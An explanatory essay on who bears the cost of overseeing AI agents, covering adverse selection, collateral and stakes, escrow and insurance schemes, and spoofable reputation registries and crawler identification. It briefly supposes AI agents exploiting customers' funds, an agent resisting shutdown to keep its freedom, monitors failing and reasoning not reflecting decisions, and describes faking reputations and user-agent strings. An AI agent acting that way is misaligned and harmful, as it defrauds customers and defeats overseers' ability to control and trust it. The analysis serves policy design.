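# Who Pays for AI Oversight, and When It Drives Out the Compliant

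## Screening, compliance costs and who ends up paying

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps and carries them out with little supervision. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, was an early commercial example that typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries or book flights. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls such systems "autopilots", in contrast to the "copilots" that produce text on request. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses an agent and answers for it.

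Usually an agent's deployer, a website it visits, the developer of its underlying model or a regulator wants to check what it does. Checking has three kinds of cost: monitoring, collateral and friction. Monitoring covers logs, audits, tests and the staff who read the results. Collateral is money that an agent or its deployer must lock up and may lose. A stake is collateral deposited before the agent acts, and slashing means taking all or part of it as a penalty. Friction is whatever makes legitimate work slower or less certain, such as identity checks, waiting periods and false positives, which are compliant actions that the overseer wrongly flags, blocks or punishes.

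These costs fall on harmless agents as well as harmful ones because an overseer usually cannot tell them apart in advance. If it could, it would simply exclude the harmful ones. Instead, it imposes the same requirements on compliant agents, which follow the rules whether or not anyone watches, and exploitative agents, which break the rules when they gain from it. (Both labels also cover the company behind the agent.) If a measure costs compliant agents nearly as much as exploitative ones, and compliant agents earn less to begin with, the compliant ones give up first. Some will stop offering the service. Others will move to an unmonitored channel, which is a way of getting the same thing done where the oversight does not reach. This movement is called displacement.

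### Paying first and paying in the end

Firms billed for oversight often pass the cost on to others through higher prices, lower wages or worse service. Economists use the word "incidence" to describe who bears a cost in the end.

Suppose a regulator requires deployers to keep a record of every job, at a cost of 1 per job. The deployer pays first, but it can raise its price by nearly 1 if its customers have no good substitute. If they can easily get the task done another way, the deployer can barely raise its price and absorbs nearly all the cost. In a competitive market, the buyers' share is roughly e_s / (e_s + e_d), where e_s is the percentage by which sellers expand supply when the price rises by 1%, and e_d is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. If e_s is 3 and e_d is 1, buyers bear about three quarters of the cost, whether the law requires buyers or sellers to pay it.

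So the side that finds it harder to leave pays more. A compliant company that refuses on principle to use unmonitored channels has fewer alternatives than its less scrupulous rivals, and it will tend to bear more of any cost that customers will not accept.

Some costs are transfers, and others are waste. When a website charges an agent a fee, the site's owner receives the money, but when a deployer's employee spends an afternoon on a form that nobody reads, no one benefits. Two measures that cost a compliant agent the same amount can therefore differ considerably in their total cost to society.

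### Used cars, and why honest sellers may want oversight

Honest participants might not do better without oversight, though complaints about compliance costs tend to assume they would. The economist George Akerlof gave the classic reason for this doubt in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Sellers of used cars know whether their cars are good, but buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of fairly good cars withdraw too.

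In Akerlof's numerical version, this ends all trade. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, sellers value a car at exactly its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is therefore worth more to a buyer than to its owner, and with full information all of them would be sold. But if buyers can't observe quality, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell at a price p, so the average car on offer has quality p/2. A buyer values that car at three quarters of p, which is less than the price. This holds at every price, so nobody trades.

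Adverse selection occurs when a change in terms makes good participants leave while bad ones stay. In Akerlof's market, it happens because there is no check on quality. The same problem applies to AI agents. A deployer that tests carefully has higher costs than one that does not, and if customers cannot see the difference, they will pay both the same. Akerlof pointed to institutions that repair such markets, including guarantees, brand names and professional licensing. Oversight that reliably identified careful deployers would do the same. Economists still disagree about how well his model describes real used-car markets, where warranties and reputations provide some assurance of quality, as they may come to do for agents.

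### When tougher terms worsen the pool

Economists have analyzed lending more fully than any other case in which one side sets terms without knowing whom it is dealing with. In *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, Stiglitz and Weiss (1981) argued that banks turn some applicants away rather than charge them more because the interest rate changes who applies.

In an invented example, two kinds of borrower each need 100. The safe borrower's project returns 120 for certain. The risky borrower's project returns 240 half the time and nothing otherwise, so its average is also 120. Neither puts up collateral, and a borrower whose project fails repays nothing. The safe borrower will take a loan at any interest rate up to 20%. The risky one will accept up to 140%, because it repays only if its project succeeds. If four in five applicants are safe, a bank that charges 20% gets back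 108 on average for every 100 it lends. At 21% every safe borrower leaves, and the bank gets back only about 60 for every 100 it lends.

Stiglitz and Weiss found that requiring more collateral can fail to solve this problem, even though it makes borrowers share the loss when a project fails. In their model, the bank offers everyone the same interest rate and collateral requirement, and cannot see how rich borrowers are or which projects they choose. Borrowers all have the same tastes, but they become more willing to accept a given gamble as they grow richer. Demanding more collateral raises the bank's return from any given borrower, who now chooses a safer project. But it also drives away poorer applicants, who are more cautious, and beyond some point this loss can outweigh the gain. Stiglitz and Weiss also argue, less formally, that people with a lot of wealth to pledge may have it because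 they gambled in the past and won.

That argument also applies well to AI agents. A required stake favors operators with access to money, and one that has profited from past misconduct may find the stake easier to fund than a careful newcomer does.

*Loan Contract Structure and Adverse Selection* (Gulesci, Madestam and Stryjan, 2018) looked for the effect among 925 very small businesses in Kampala, Uganda. When offered a typical hypothetical loan, at 25% annual interest with collateral equal to the full amount, 14% of owners said they would take it. That rose to 28% when the collateral requirement was halved. The newly interested owners came disproportionately from less risky firms, whether risk was judged by the owner's aversion to risk or by how unpredictable the firm's sales were, even after controlling for wealth. Because the loans were hypothetical, the study measures stated intentions.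 Still, it surveyed a representative sample of firms, including those that never borrow, which data on existing borrowers leave out.

### A menu that sorts

The economist Helmut Bester reached a more hopeful result in *Screening vs. Rationing in Credit Markets with Imperfect Information* (1985). In his model, banks offer two contracts, one with high collateral and a low interest rate, the other with little collateral and a high rate. A borrower with a safe project expects to lose the collateral only rarely and takes the first, while a borrower with a risky project expects to lose it often and prefers to pay the higher rate. The bank can then infer from each borrower's choice how risky the project is, which it could not observe directly. Economists call this screening, which means setting terms that some kinds of participant will accept and others will refuse, so that the party setting them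 can tell the kinds apart.

Stiglitz and Weiss's result differs from Bester's because their bank must give every borrower the same contract, whereas his sets collateral and interest together and lets borrowers choose between combinations. Bester's borrowers also differ from one another in fewer ways. *Screening good borrowers* (Comeig, Del Brio and Fernández, 2010) describes his model as one in which all firms start with the same wealth and vary only in the riskiness of their projects, so their willingness to pledge collateral reflects only risk.

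Capra, Comeig and Fernandez (2009), in *Moral hazard and credit screening*, built such a menu in the laboratory, with 44 students making 220 choices. Half the students had a project with a 90% chance of paying 600 units, and half had one with a 50% chance of paying 1,080, so both projects paid 540 on average. Each student started a round with 300 units and could buy the project on either of two contracts. In the first round, one contract had a price of 360 and no deposit, and the other had a price of 166 and a deposit of 300, which was lost if the project failed. Counting the starting money, a student with the safer project could expect about 661 from the deposit contract and 516 from the other. For a student with the riskier project, the deposit contract was worth less than the other, at 607 compared with 660.

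The students mostly chose as Bester predicted. Those with safer projects took the high-deposit contract, which was meant for them, in 85.5% of their choices, against 31.8% for those with riskier projects. The sorting weakened when Capra and colleagues let students swap to a riskier project after signing. High-deposit choices in the safer group fell from 94 out of 110 to 57, and in two thirds of those 57 cases the student swapped anyway. An overseer of AI agents faces the same difficulty whenever a deployer can change an agent's instructions after admission. All the students had the 300 units to deposit, so the experiment leaves out the differences in wealth that cause the trouble in Stiglitz and Weiss's model.

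Field evidence is thinner. Comeig and colleagues studied 323 loans that 28 Spanish banks made to small and medium-sized firms between 1982 and 1998. Of these, 172 had real-estate collateral and a low interest rate, and 151 had no collateral and a high rate. Borrowers who later repaid were more likely to have taken the collateral contract. But repayment is an imperfect guide to what kind of borrower someone was at the outset, because an owner who stands to lose a building has a strong reason to repay whatever the project was like. *On the Use of Collateral* (Coco, 2000) surveyed the earlier research and concluded that the evidence did not fit the idea that collateral signals a project's quality, and fitted better with the idea that it changes how borrowers behave once they have the loan.

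Theorists have also disputed the menu. Bester claimed in a 1984 paper, quoted in Clemenz's *Screening vs. Rationing* (1986), that in equilibrium "no borrower ... is rejected". Stiglitz and Weiss replied in *Macro-Economic Equilibrium and Credit Rationing* (1987) with a model in which banks use collateral and interest together and still turn applicants away. Borrowers in the model are rich or poor, and each can choose a safe or a risky way to run the project. The rich can pledge more collateral but are also more willing to take risks, so a large pledge no longer identifies a safe borrower.

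A flat deposit is therefore the riskier design for oversight. Offering a choice, such as a large stake with quick approval or a small stake with slow review, is more likely to sort agents by how they intend to behave, provided that willingness to post a stake depends mainly on that intention and only slightly on the deployer's wealth.

### Hassle as a filter

Friction can also screen people, as Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued for welfare programmes in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982). A government that wants to help poor people but cannot easily verify who is poor can attach an ordeal to the benefit, such as a queue, a tedious form or a demeaning interview. The ordeal itself produces nothing, but if it deters better-off people more than poor people, the government can afford to give more to each person who remains, and the programme may do more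 good overall.

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, tested that condition on disability benefits in the United States, using closures of the local Social Security offices where people get help with their applications. After a closure, nearby applications fell by 10% and the number of recipients fell by 16%. Because the number of recipients fell by more, the closures had disproportionately discouraged people who would have qualified. The effects were largest among applicants with little education and moderately severe conditions. The added hassle favoured applicants who could cope with paperwork, and the people the programme was meant to serve were the least able to do so.

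An ordeal for AI agents should be judged by whom it burdens most. An operator that runs thousands of accounts can write software once to get through a registration form, while a small deployer with a single agent fills it in by hand. A check that requires something hard to copy, such as a verified legal identity, is more likely to burden the operator with thousands of accounts.

### A stake, worked through

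A small model with invented numbers combines these forces. In it, each agent's type is fixed, so a compliant agent never misbehaves and an exploitative agent always does. Several proposals for markets where agents trade with each other include stakes of this kind.

A job pays 10. Meeting the rules costs 2 per job, and exploitative agents pay this too, since they have to look compliant to get in. Misconduct earns them another 40. Every agent posts a stake S, and tying up the money costs 1% of S per job. The overseer catches exploitative agents half the time and takes their whole stake, though they keep the 10 and the 40. It also wrongly takes a compliant agent's stake 1% of the time. An agent that stays away earns nothing.

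A compliant agent expects to earn

10 − 2 − 0.01S − 0.01S = 8 − 0.02S.

It takes part only if this is at least zero, so S can be at most 400. Economists call this a participation constraint, the condition that taking part must be worth at least as much as the best alternative. An exploitative agent expects

10 − 2 + 40 − 0.01S − 0.5S = 48 − 0.51S,

which is negative once S exceeds about 94. Any stake between 94 and 400 therefore keeps exploitative agents out and compliant agents in.

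At a stake of 100, a compliant agent spends 2 on following the rules, 1 on tied-up capital and an expected 1 on wrongful penalties, which leaves it 6 of the 10. Exploitative agents pay nothing because they have left. In general, when screening works, the only participants left to pay for it are those it was not meant to keep out. Complaints that oversight falls on the innocent can therefore be accurate even when the scheme works.

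The workable range is fragile, as the table shows. Each row makes one change to the starting case.

| Change | Highest stake a compliant agent accepts | Stake above which exploitative agents stay out | Workable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 400 | 94 | 94 to 400 |
| Overseer catches 5% of exploitative agents | 400 | 800 | none |
| Misconduct gains 200 | 400 | 408 | none |
| Wrongful penalties rise to 10% | 73 | 94 | none |
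| Tying up money costs 10% of the stake | 73 | 80 | none |
| Unmonitored channel worth 3 to compliant agents | 250 | 94 | 94 to 250 |
| Customers pay 12 for a job | 500 | 98 | 98 to 500 |

Screening fails most obviously when detection is poor. If the overseer catches only one exploitative agent in twenty, a stake of 500 leaves a compliant agent losing 2 per job on average and an exploitative agent making 18. A regulator who responded to weak detection by raising the stake from 300 to 500 would drive out the compliant agents it wanted to keep. In the starting case, the overseer has to catch a little over 11% of exploitative agents before any stake works.

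The general condition is compact. Write m for the margin on a job before the stake (8 here), g for the gain from misconduct, k for the cost of holding the stake, d for the detection rate and f for the rate of wrongful penalties. A workable stake exists when

(k + d) / (k + f) > (m + g) / m.

The left side is the ratio of what each unit of stake costs an exploitative agent to what it costs a compliant one, which is 25.5 in the starting case. The right side is the ratio of what each stands to gain from the job, which is 6. The cost of capital appears in both the numerator and denominator of the left side because every agent pays it regardless of behaviour. A higher cost of capital therefore lowers this ratio and makes a stake less effective at separating the two types of agent, even if detection stays as good as before.

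An unmonitored channel worth 3 lowers the compliant agent's limit from 400 to 250, because taking part in the scheme must now earn the agent at least 3. If exploitative agents could make 20 in that channel, a stake of only 55 would be enough to make them leave the overseen market. That market would then look clean, but the misconduct would continue unmonitored.

Akerlof's argument applies again in the last row of the table. Suppose customers who trust the market will pay 12 for a job that used to bring 10. At a stake of 100, a compliant agent then keeps 8, the same as it would have earned at the old price with no stake. Any larger premium leaves it better off with oversight than without. If exploitative agents had been free to enter and had driven the price down to 5, the compliant agent would have kept 3. Whether oversight burdens or protects honest agents therefore depends heavily on how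 much customers will pay for the assurance, which the theory cannot determine.

Real agents and their deployers are not fixed types. One that could choose how to behave would compare the two payoffs and behave well once the stake exceeded about 82, so the same deposit can deter misconduct as well as filter entrants. The detection rate depends on how much the overseer spends on monitoring, a cost the model omits.

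### Why fixed costs weigh more on small firms

In the model, compliance costs 2 per job, but many compliance expenses, such as a legal review, a security certificate or an annual audit, are much the same whether a firm runs a thousand jobs a year or a million. Suppose they total 20,000 a year. A deployer with 10,000 jobs still pays 2 per job. One with 4,000 jobs pays 5, and the largest stake it will accept drops from 400 to 250. One with 2,000 jobs pays 10, which is everything a job brings in, so it closes or never opens, however honest it is. Researchers have measured such differences by firm size under European privacy law.

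The two kinds of cost also fall on different people at first. A per-use cost makes each extra job more expensive, so firms tend to include it in the price. A fixed cost does not change what one more job costs, and a firm that raised its price to recover it would risk losing customers to a larger rival. In the short run, owners therefore absorb the cost or leave the market. If enough small firms leave, the remaining firms face less competition and can charge more. Customers then start to pay too, and a large firm may end up gaining from a rule whose cost it complained about.

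There is still a reasonable case for fixed costs. If an overseer bans agents it catches and charges a fee for each new registration, a compliant deployer pays once and spreads the fee over years of work. If the overseer catches an exploitative deployer on half its jobs, that deployer must register again about every two jobs. The fee then falls mostly on the exploitative deployer, provided the overseer can recognise returning offenders and seldom bans anyone by mistake.

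### Where AI agents differ from people

All of this theory concerns borrowers, car sellers and benefit claimants, who respond to money and know roughly what they are doing. Kolt doubts that the usual tools for governing human agents (incentives, monitoring and penalties) carry over easily to software.

Incentives rely on self-interest, which an AI agent may not have. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey as saying that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Fines and reputational damage may not influence such a system. Developers could perhaps make an agent care about its own funds, but this would create a conflict of interest between the agent and the person it works for, which is the problem incentives are meant to solve. Similarly, an agent that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down.

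This objection is less damaging to the stake model than it looks, because the money belongs to the deployer, who cares about losing it, chooses the agent, writes its instructions and can switch it off. Kolt notes a related argument by the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that companies that produce AI systems may be highly sensitive to their reputations and could train their agents accordingly. A penalty works as long as it reaches someone who can change what the agent does, but it works less well when the deployer is hard to trace or has nothing to lose.

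Kolt's point about competence is harder to answer. While human agents often cause harm because their interests differ from their employer's, AI agents often do so because they get an unfamiliar situation wrong, as when a customer-service agent misstates a company's policy. A deployer may therefore break a rule despite intending to comply fully. In the model, this has the same effect as a higher rate of lost stakes among compliant agents, and with the other numbers unchanged, the workable range disappears once that rate passes about 7.5%. Penalties may push out deployers who were trying to follow the rules, even if each penalty is for a real violation. Better testing would reduce such errors but raise compliance costs.

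A person cannot monitor everything a fast agent does, and Kolt adds that some work, such as running an online shop, is hard to evaluate even with a full record. Agents can also create other agents to handle parts of a task, which adds to what must be monitored. Close human supervision would remove much of the reason for using an agent. Researchers are developing AI systems to monitor agents, but these systems can fail in the same ways, and people who trust them too much may check less themselves.

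An AI agent is in some ways easier to check than a human employee, because it can record its own actions automatically and in detail. Its developer can often read the intermediate reasoning it writes while planning, although that text may not reflect how it actually reached a decision. Researchers can also run experiments on it that they could not run on an employee. The developer holds much of this information, so the same check can be cheap for the developer and expensive for a regulator, a website or a customer.

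## Deposits that AI agents forfeit for misconduct

A customer cheated by an AI agent cannot sue the software as they could a human contractor, and may never find out who runs it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that escrow, in which a third party holds money until agreed conditions are met, can replace courts in such cases. The third party in this proposal is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together) that pays out automatically. When one agent hires another to run a computation, it pays the fee into the contract. The hired agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the program checks the proof and releases the fee.

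Withholding an agent's fee keeps customers from paying for nothing, but it gives little protection when the agent can do far more damage than the fee is worth, such as when it handles a customer's savings. Several designs therefore also require the agent to put down a deposit, which it forfeits for misconduct.

### From deposit to verdict

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand work to one another, describes such a deposit as an escrow bond. The agent deposits the bond before it starts the job. Anyone who disputes the result must put up a matching bond, and a panel then rules. The agent loses its bond if the panel rules against it and otherwise gets it back.

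The matching bond protects compliant agents by making baseless complaints expensive. It also prevents honest customers without spare money from disputing bad results.

Whether a deposit works depends on the verdict, and some work is much easier to judge than other work. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a computer can check a mathematical proof or formally verified code, whereas open-ended research needs either an agent the customer already trusts or expensive human review. A deposit on a research report is therefore a weak safeguard, because the panel will miss some bad work and punish some good work.

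### A $10 currency exchange

The Agentic Risk Standard adds an insurer to this arrangement. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Quantifying Trust* as a common set of rules for paying agents and compensating their customers. For jobs that put only the fee at risk, such as making slides, the standard relies on escrow. It adds insurance and collateral for jobs in which the agent gets control of the customer's money before anyone can check the outcome.

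In their running example, a user called Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. Andy's assistant agent offers a $0.50 fee, the agent that will make the exchange asks for $2, and they settle on $2. Both sides sign the terms, and the assistant puts the fee into escrow. The exchange agent then asks an underwriter, the party that prices and takes on the risk, to cover the $10. The underwriter agrees on condition that Andy pays a $0.20 premium and the exchange agent locks up $1 of collateral.

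Once both have done so, the agent receives the $10, makes the exchange through a bank and submits the receipt. An evaluator compares the receipt with the signed terms. If the exchange went through as agreed, the agent collects its $2 and gets its $1 back. If the money was lost in a way the policy covers, Andy gets his fee back and files a claim. The agent can then lose its collateral, and the underwriter pays Andy's loss up to the policy's limit.

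These sums are illustrative. If the whole $10 is lost, the agent's collateral covers $1 and the underwriter pays the other $9. A premium of $0.20 covers the underwriter's expected loss only if the chance of a total loss is below about 2.2%.

The agent can also refuse to post the collateral. Andy must then either cancel or sign an override, which records that he accepts the whole risk. If he signs, the agent receives his $10 with no collateral at stake and no underwriter to cover a loss.

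At 5% a year, locking up $1 for a day costs about a hundredth of a cent, so an agent that refuses probably expects to fail or distrusts the evaluator, rather than worrying about the cost of capital. A customer who reasoned this way would often cancel, and the refusal would then help screen agents. But the override lets the job go ahead anyway, unmonitored, so an exploitative agent that finds enough impatient customers need never post a stake.

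### What the simulation measured

Hua and colleagues tested the design on 5,000 simulated jobs with an average failure risk of 15%. The underwriter set a premium and a collateral requirement for each job. Customers estimated their expected loss from an imperfect memory of 100 past jobs, and bought cover when that estimate exceeded the premium.

When the underwriter knew each job's true risk and charged a premium equal to its expected loss, customers bought cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their average loss was 61% lower than without underwriting. But the underwriter finished 1,412 in debt. At double the premium, customers bought cover for only 12.6% of jobs, and their average loss was only 24% lower. With a 60% markup, the underwriter finished 9,431 ahead.

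Customers did best when the underwriter recognised none of the risk. It then charged very little, 82% of jobs had cover, and losses fell by as much as 91%. But the underwriter ended 67,483 in debt, and a real one would have stopped paying claims long before that. High take-up is therefore poor evidence that an insurance scheme for agents works.

The simulation is much less informative about providers, because Hua and colleagues assumed how they would behave. They set a provider's chance of posting collateral at 90% when the requirement is negligible, falling in a straight line to 10% when it equals the full value of the job. When a provider refuses, the customer goes ahead without collateral half the time. If the requirement is half the job's value, then half the providers refuse, a quarter of the jobs never happen and another quarter go ahead unprotected. Reliable and unreliable providers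 follow the same rule, so the simulation cannot show whether collateral drives out the compliant ones.

In the tests that varied the markup, the collateral requirement prevented roughly 15 to 20% of failures by stopping the jobs in which they would have occurred. It must also have stopped some jobs that would have succeeded, but none of the study's four measures counts them.

Customers bought cover most often, on 30.1% of jobs, under a schedule that required collateral of half the job's value at a 15% risk of failure. They bought it least often, on 10.6%, under a schedule that required almost no collateral at that risk. Hua and colleagues conclude that heavier collateral reduces participation, but customers bought more cover under the heavier of these two schedules. The likely reason is that the underwriter charges only for the part of a loss that collateral does not cover. More collateral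 therefore lowers the customer's premium and shifts the cost to the provider. A real provider would try to recover that cost through a higher fee, which the simulation leaves out.

### Honest work or cashing in

An agent with a good reputation risks losing that as well as its deposit. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, modelled an agent that can either keep working honestly or exploit its reputation to steal what customers have entrusted to it, then start again, for example under a new name. A better reputation brings in more business, which makes honesty more rewarding but also gives the agent more to steal.

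For each dollar of business in a period, an honest agent earns a fee f and must lock up a stake κ. Each dollar locked up costs it a per period, so its margin is

f − aκ,

before it spends anything on the quality of its work. A cheating agent gets θ − κ per dollar once, where θ is the share it can steal. It then pays a fixed cost to start again and has very little business at first. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a dollar due next period. A steady income of 1 per period is therefore worth 1/(1 − β) in total.

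In the paper's baseline, the fee is 6% of an agent's business, a cheat can take 70%, and starting again costs 0.05, on a scale where 1 is the most business any agent can attract. Suppose β is 0.9, a is 0.03, and reputations change so slowly that an agent can treat its own as fixed. With no stake, the busiest agent earns 0.06 per period from honest work, worth 0.60 in total. Cheating is worth about 0.66 after the cost of starting again, so the agent cheats. An agent with three tenths as much business stays honest, because honest work is worth 0.18 to it and cheating about 0.165. A 10% stake makes the busiest agent honest too, because honest work is then worth 0.57 to it and cheating about 0.555.

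The stake made honest work less valuable as well, by 0.03 in this case. In general, an extra dollar of stake costs a cheat one dollar, once. It costs an honest agent a in every period, or a/(1 − β) in total. The two are equal when

a = 1 − β.

A larger stake always makes cheating relatively less attractive if locked-up money costs less than this threshold. Above the threshold, a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat, but only for agents with enough business, because an agent that cheats and starts again must post stakes too. A deployer is close to the threshold if its money could earn about the same rate elsewhere as the rate at which it discounts future income, so the threshold is not extreme.

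Gatta and colleagues also use a setting beyond the threshold, with a fee of 10%, a stealable share of 99%, β at 0.95 and a at 0.075. For the busiest agent, raising the stake from zero to 20% cuts the value of honest work from 2.00 to 1.70 and the value of cheating from about 0.96 to 0.76. Honest work is still much better than cheating, but its advantage shrinks from 1.04 to 0.94.

Gatta and colleagues prove that when reputations are effectively fixed, raising the stake never enlarges the set of reputations at which cheating pays. Agents in the perverse case are so far from cheating that a somewhat stronger temptation does not change what they do. When Gatta and colleagues let reputations move faster and solved the model by computer, larger stakes still generally shrank the set.

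The proof relies on restrictions that keep f − aκ above zero, so that honest work always earns something before the cost of quality. Gatta and colleagues call the excluded case, where the cost of capital consumes the whole fee, "over-staking". They suggest that stakes might then defeat their own purpose, but leave this for later work. A compliant agent would also be expected to quit in this case, but the model gives agents no option to leave, so it cannot be used to predict when stakes drive honest agents out.

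Deposits can hurt compliant agents even when they stay in the market. Assuming that agents never cheat, Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger deposit never raises the effort an agent puts into its work and can lower it. Good work improves the agent's reputation and brings in more business, but more business requires a larger deposit, which reduces the reward for good work. Customers bear part of the burden through worse service. Gatta and colleagues advise setting the deposit no higher than needed to prevent cheating.

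### A $376,000 deposit for a dollar of computing

The deposit needed to deter misconduct can be surprisingly high. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy of agents on a blockchain in which every agent has a human owner who answers for it. Ruan and Zhang calculate the deposit that would deter an agent from stealing the full value of a $100,000 project.

In their calculation, three agents carry out the same task and two must agree on the result. Each honest agent has a 50% chance of noticing a subtle manipulation, and each agent has a 12% chance of being willing to collude. Together these figures give an 80.5% chance of catching a cheat, which then loses 33% of its stake. The expected penalty must be at least $100,000, so the stake must be

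$100,000 / (0.805 × 0.33) ≈ $376,000.

Ruan and Zhang recommend three times as much in practice, or about $1.13 million, in case the estimates are wrong.

A compliant agent gets its deposit back, so it pays only for having the money tied up. At 5% a year, that costs about $52 a day, or $155 for a three-day job. Ruan and Zhang put the computing cost of a task at between $0.10 and $1. An operator whose capital costs 20% a year would need about $620 to cover the same three days, so a rival paying 5% can underbid it by more than $460, regardless of how good or honest either of them is. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that deposits this large may concentrate the work among institutions, staking pools and others with idle money, although the design is supposed to be open to everyone.

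A capital cost of $155 is very little compared with a $100,000 project. But the stake depends on how much an agent could steal, while the agent's pay depends on what the work is worth. An agent offered $50 for a small task with access to the full $100,000 would lose money after paying the $155, so it turns the job down.

Wrongful penalties could cost compliant agents much more than capital does. A 33% penalty on a $376,000 stake is about $124,000. If the overseer wrongly penalised one compliant agent in a hundred, the expected loss would be about $1,240 per job, eight times the cost of capital over three days. Ruan and Zhang include capital and computing costs, but not this risk, when they calculate the lowest reward an honest agent would accept.

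Partial slashing also ties up more money than necessary. If an agent lost its whole stake for cheating, a stake of about $124,000 would be enough. The penalty, deserved or not, would be the same as under partial slashing, but the agent would tie up only a third as much money.

Better checking reduces the required stake, within limits. With five agents repeating the task instead of three, each would need to post about $324,000, but if all five have to post a stake, the total locked up rises from $1.1 million to $1.6 million. The checkers may also make the same mistakes, for example because they all run on the same language model. If they always did, the required stake would rise to about $631,000. Some misconduct, such as quietly wasting computing resources, may escape every check in the design, in which case no stake is large enough to deter it.

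All these figures are calculated from assumed rates of detection and collusion, which Ruan and Zhang have not yet measured. The stakes in their prototype range from $0.38 to $5 per task, and they say the smallest stake deters only thefts worth less than about ten cents.

### Making stakes cheaper to post

The simplest remedy is to limit how much each agent can steal. Ruan and Zhang calculate that if one task exposes only 7.5% of the project's value, the stake falls to about $28,000, and tying it up for three days at 5% a year costs less than $12.

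Another option is to pay interest on stakes, which Gatta and colleagues suggest as a way to reduce a. If the escrow account paid 4%, the operator with 5% capital would pay about $31 for three days instead of $155, while the operator with 20% capital would still pay about $495. The gap between them would remain more than $460, and each would still need $376,000 upfront to take part. Someone also has to fund the interest, and if it comes from investing the stakes, the stakes may be worth less when a victim needs compensation.

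Small operators could instead pool their money. Ruan and Zhang propose a shared stake modelled on existing pools for Ethereum, a large blockchain whose operators post stakes, but leave the details for later. However, pooling weakens the penalty. If ten members share the $376,000 equally and one steals $100,000, the pool loses about $124,000, of which the thief bears only about $12,400. The other members would have to vet newcomers, expel offenders or recover the money from them, so the pool would have to do and pay for its own monitoring.

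Insurance replaces a large deposit with a smaller regular payment. Hua and colleagues compare their standard to construction, where a contractor buys a performance bond and the issuer pays if the project fails. An underwriter that covers many unrelated jobs can hold much less money than the agents would have to lock up separately. Careful agents benefit if the underwriter can recognise them and charge them less. Hua and colleagues warn that if it overestimates their risk, good providers face unwarranted collateral demands. Insurance works best for losses that can be priced, and they note that there is no agreed way to value the harm from a defamatory statement or a breach of privacy.

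A market could also lower the stake as an agent builds a record of good work. This rewards compliant agents that stay, but newcomers still have to post the full amount when they can least afford it. It also weakens the deterrent for agents with the most business to steal. With the baseline values used earlier, a stake of about 8% is enough to keep the busiest agent honest, so a discount for a good record could be safe if it left at least that much in place. Waiving the stake would bring back cheating among the agents with the best reputations. The discount also works only if the record is genuine.

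### Track records on a public registry

ERC-8004, a standard for identifying and rating AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, gives some idea of how reliable such records are. It went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and has three registries, for identities, customer feedback and independent checks of agents' work.

Many of the registered identities are empty. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) examines the first 10,000, all of which appeared within eight hours of the launch. Of these, 7,856 had no link to a description of the agent, and Liu could retrieve and read the descriptions of only 72. Feedback was also sparse. There were 980 entries covering 628 agents, and a single address wrote 65.8% of the entries. Liu does not treat this as proof of manipulation, and the address could belong to an automated service that tests whether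 agents respond.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, followed the standard on three blockchains until May 13, 2026, when it had more than 170,000 registrations. They looked for reviewers that appeared to be fake accounts acting together and removed their feedback.

| Finding by Xiong and colleagues | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
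| Share with a valid file listing at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Share of reviewers flagged as fake | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The standard forbids an agent's owner from rating it, but an owner can easily open other accounts. A review also doesn't have to refer to a job that took place. Xiong and colleagues found that few entries are based on a verifiable interaction, and that a single extreme score can move an agent's average.

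If a market lowered stakes for agents with good ratings of this kind, an exploitative agent could buy the discount for a few cents. Even at a thousand times the median cost, a false reputation on Ethereum would cost $55, compared with a stake of $376,000. A compliant newcomer would pay the full stake while it waited for real customers to review it.

The standard's third registry was meant to provide stronger evidence by letting validators repeat an agent's work, with their own stake at risk, and record whether the result holds up. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of this registry on the main networks they studied, and Liu describes it as not yet meaningfully populated. So neither dataset can show how often staked checks catch exploitative agents or punish compliant ones.

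## Websites that ask AI agents to identify themselves or pay a toll

A market can demand a deposit because agents have to join it before they can trade. Most websites let any program request a page without joining, and the site's owner pays for the computing and bandwidth needed to answer. Owners who want to control this traffic usually ask programs to identify themselves and follow posted rules. Some also make each visitor's device do a small computation before the page loads.

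### How a site recognises an agent

The oldest tool is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner lists which programs should stay out of which pages. Willison, in *10 items tagged “robots-txt”*, quotes a two-line rule that the news site The Verge used in 2024. It tells ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches a page when a ChatGPT user asks about it, to stay out of the whole site. Nothing enforces the rule, so it works only if a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, is set up to read the file and obey it.

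Programs identify themselves with a user-agent string, a line of text sent with each request. The string Amazon publishes for its crawler contains the name Amazonbot, so a site can block the crawler by looking for that word. But a program's author can choose any string, including one that makes the program look like a customer's browser or Amazon's crawler. Amazon also publishes the internet addresses its crawler uses, which helps sites spot impostors.

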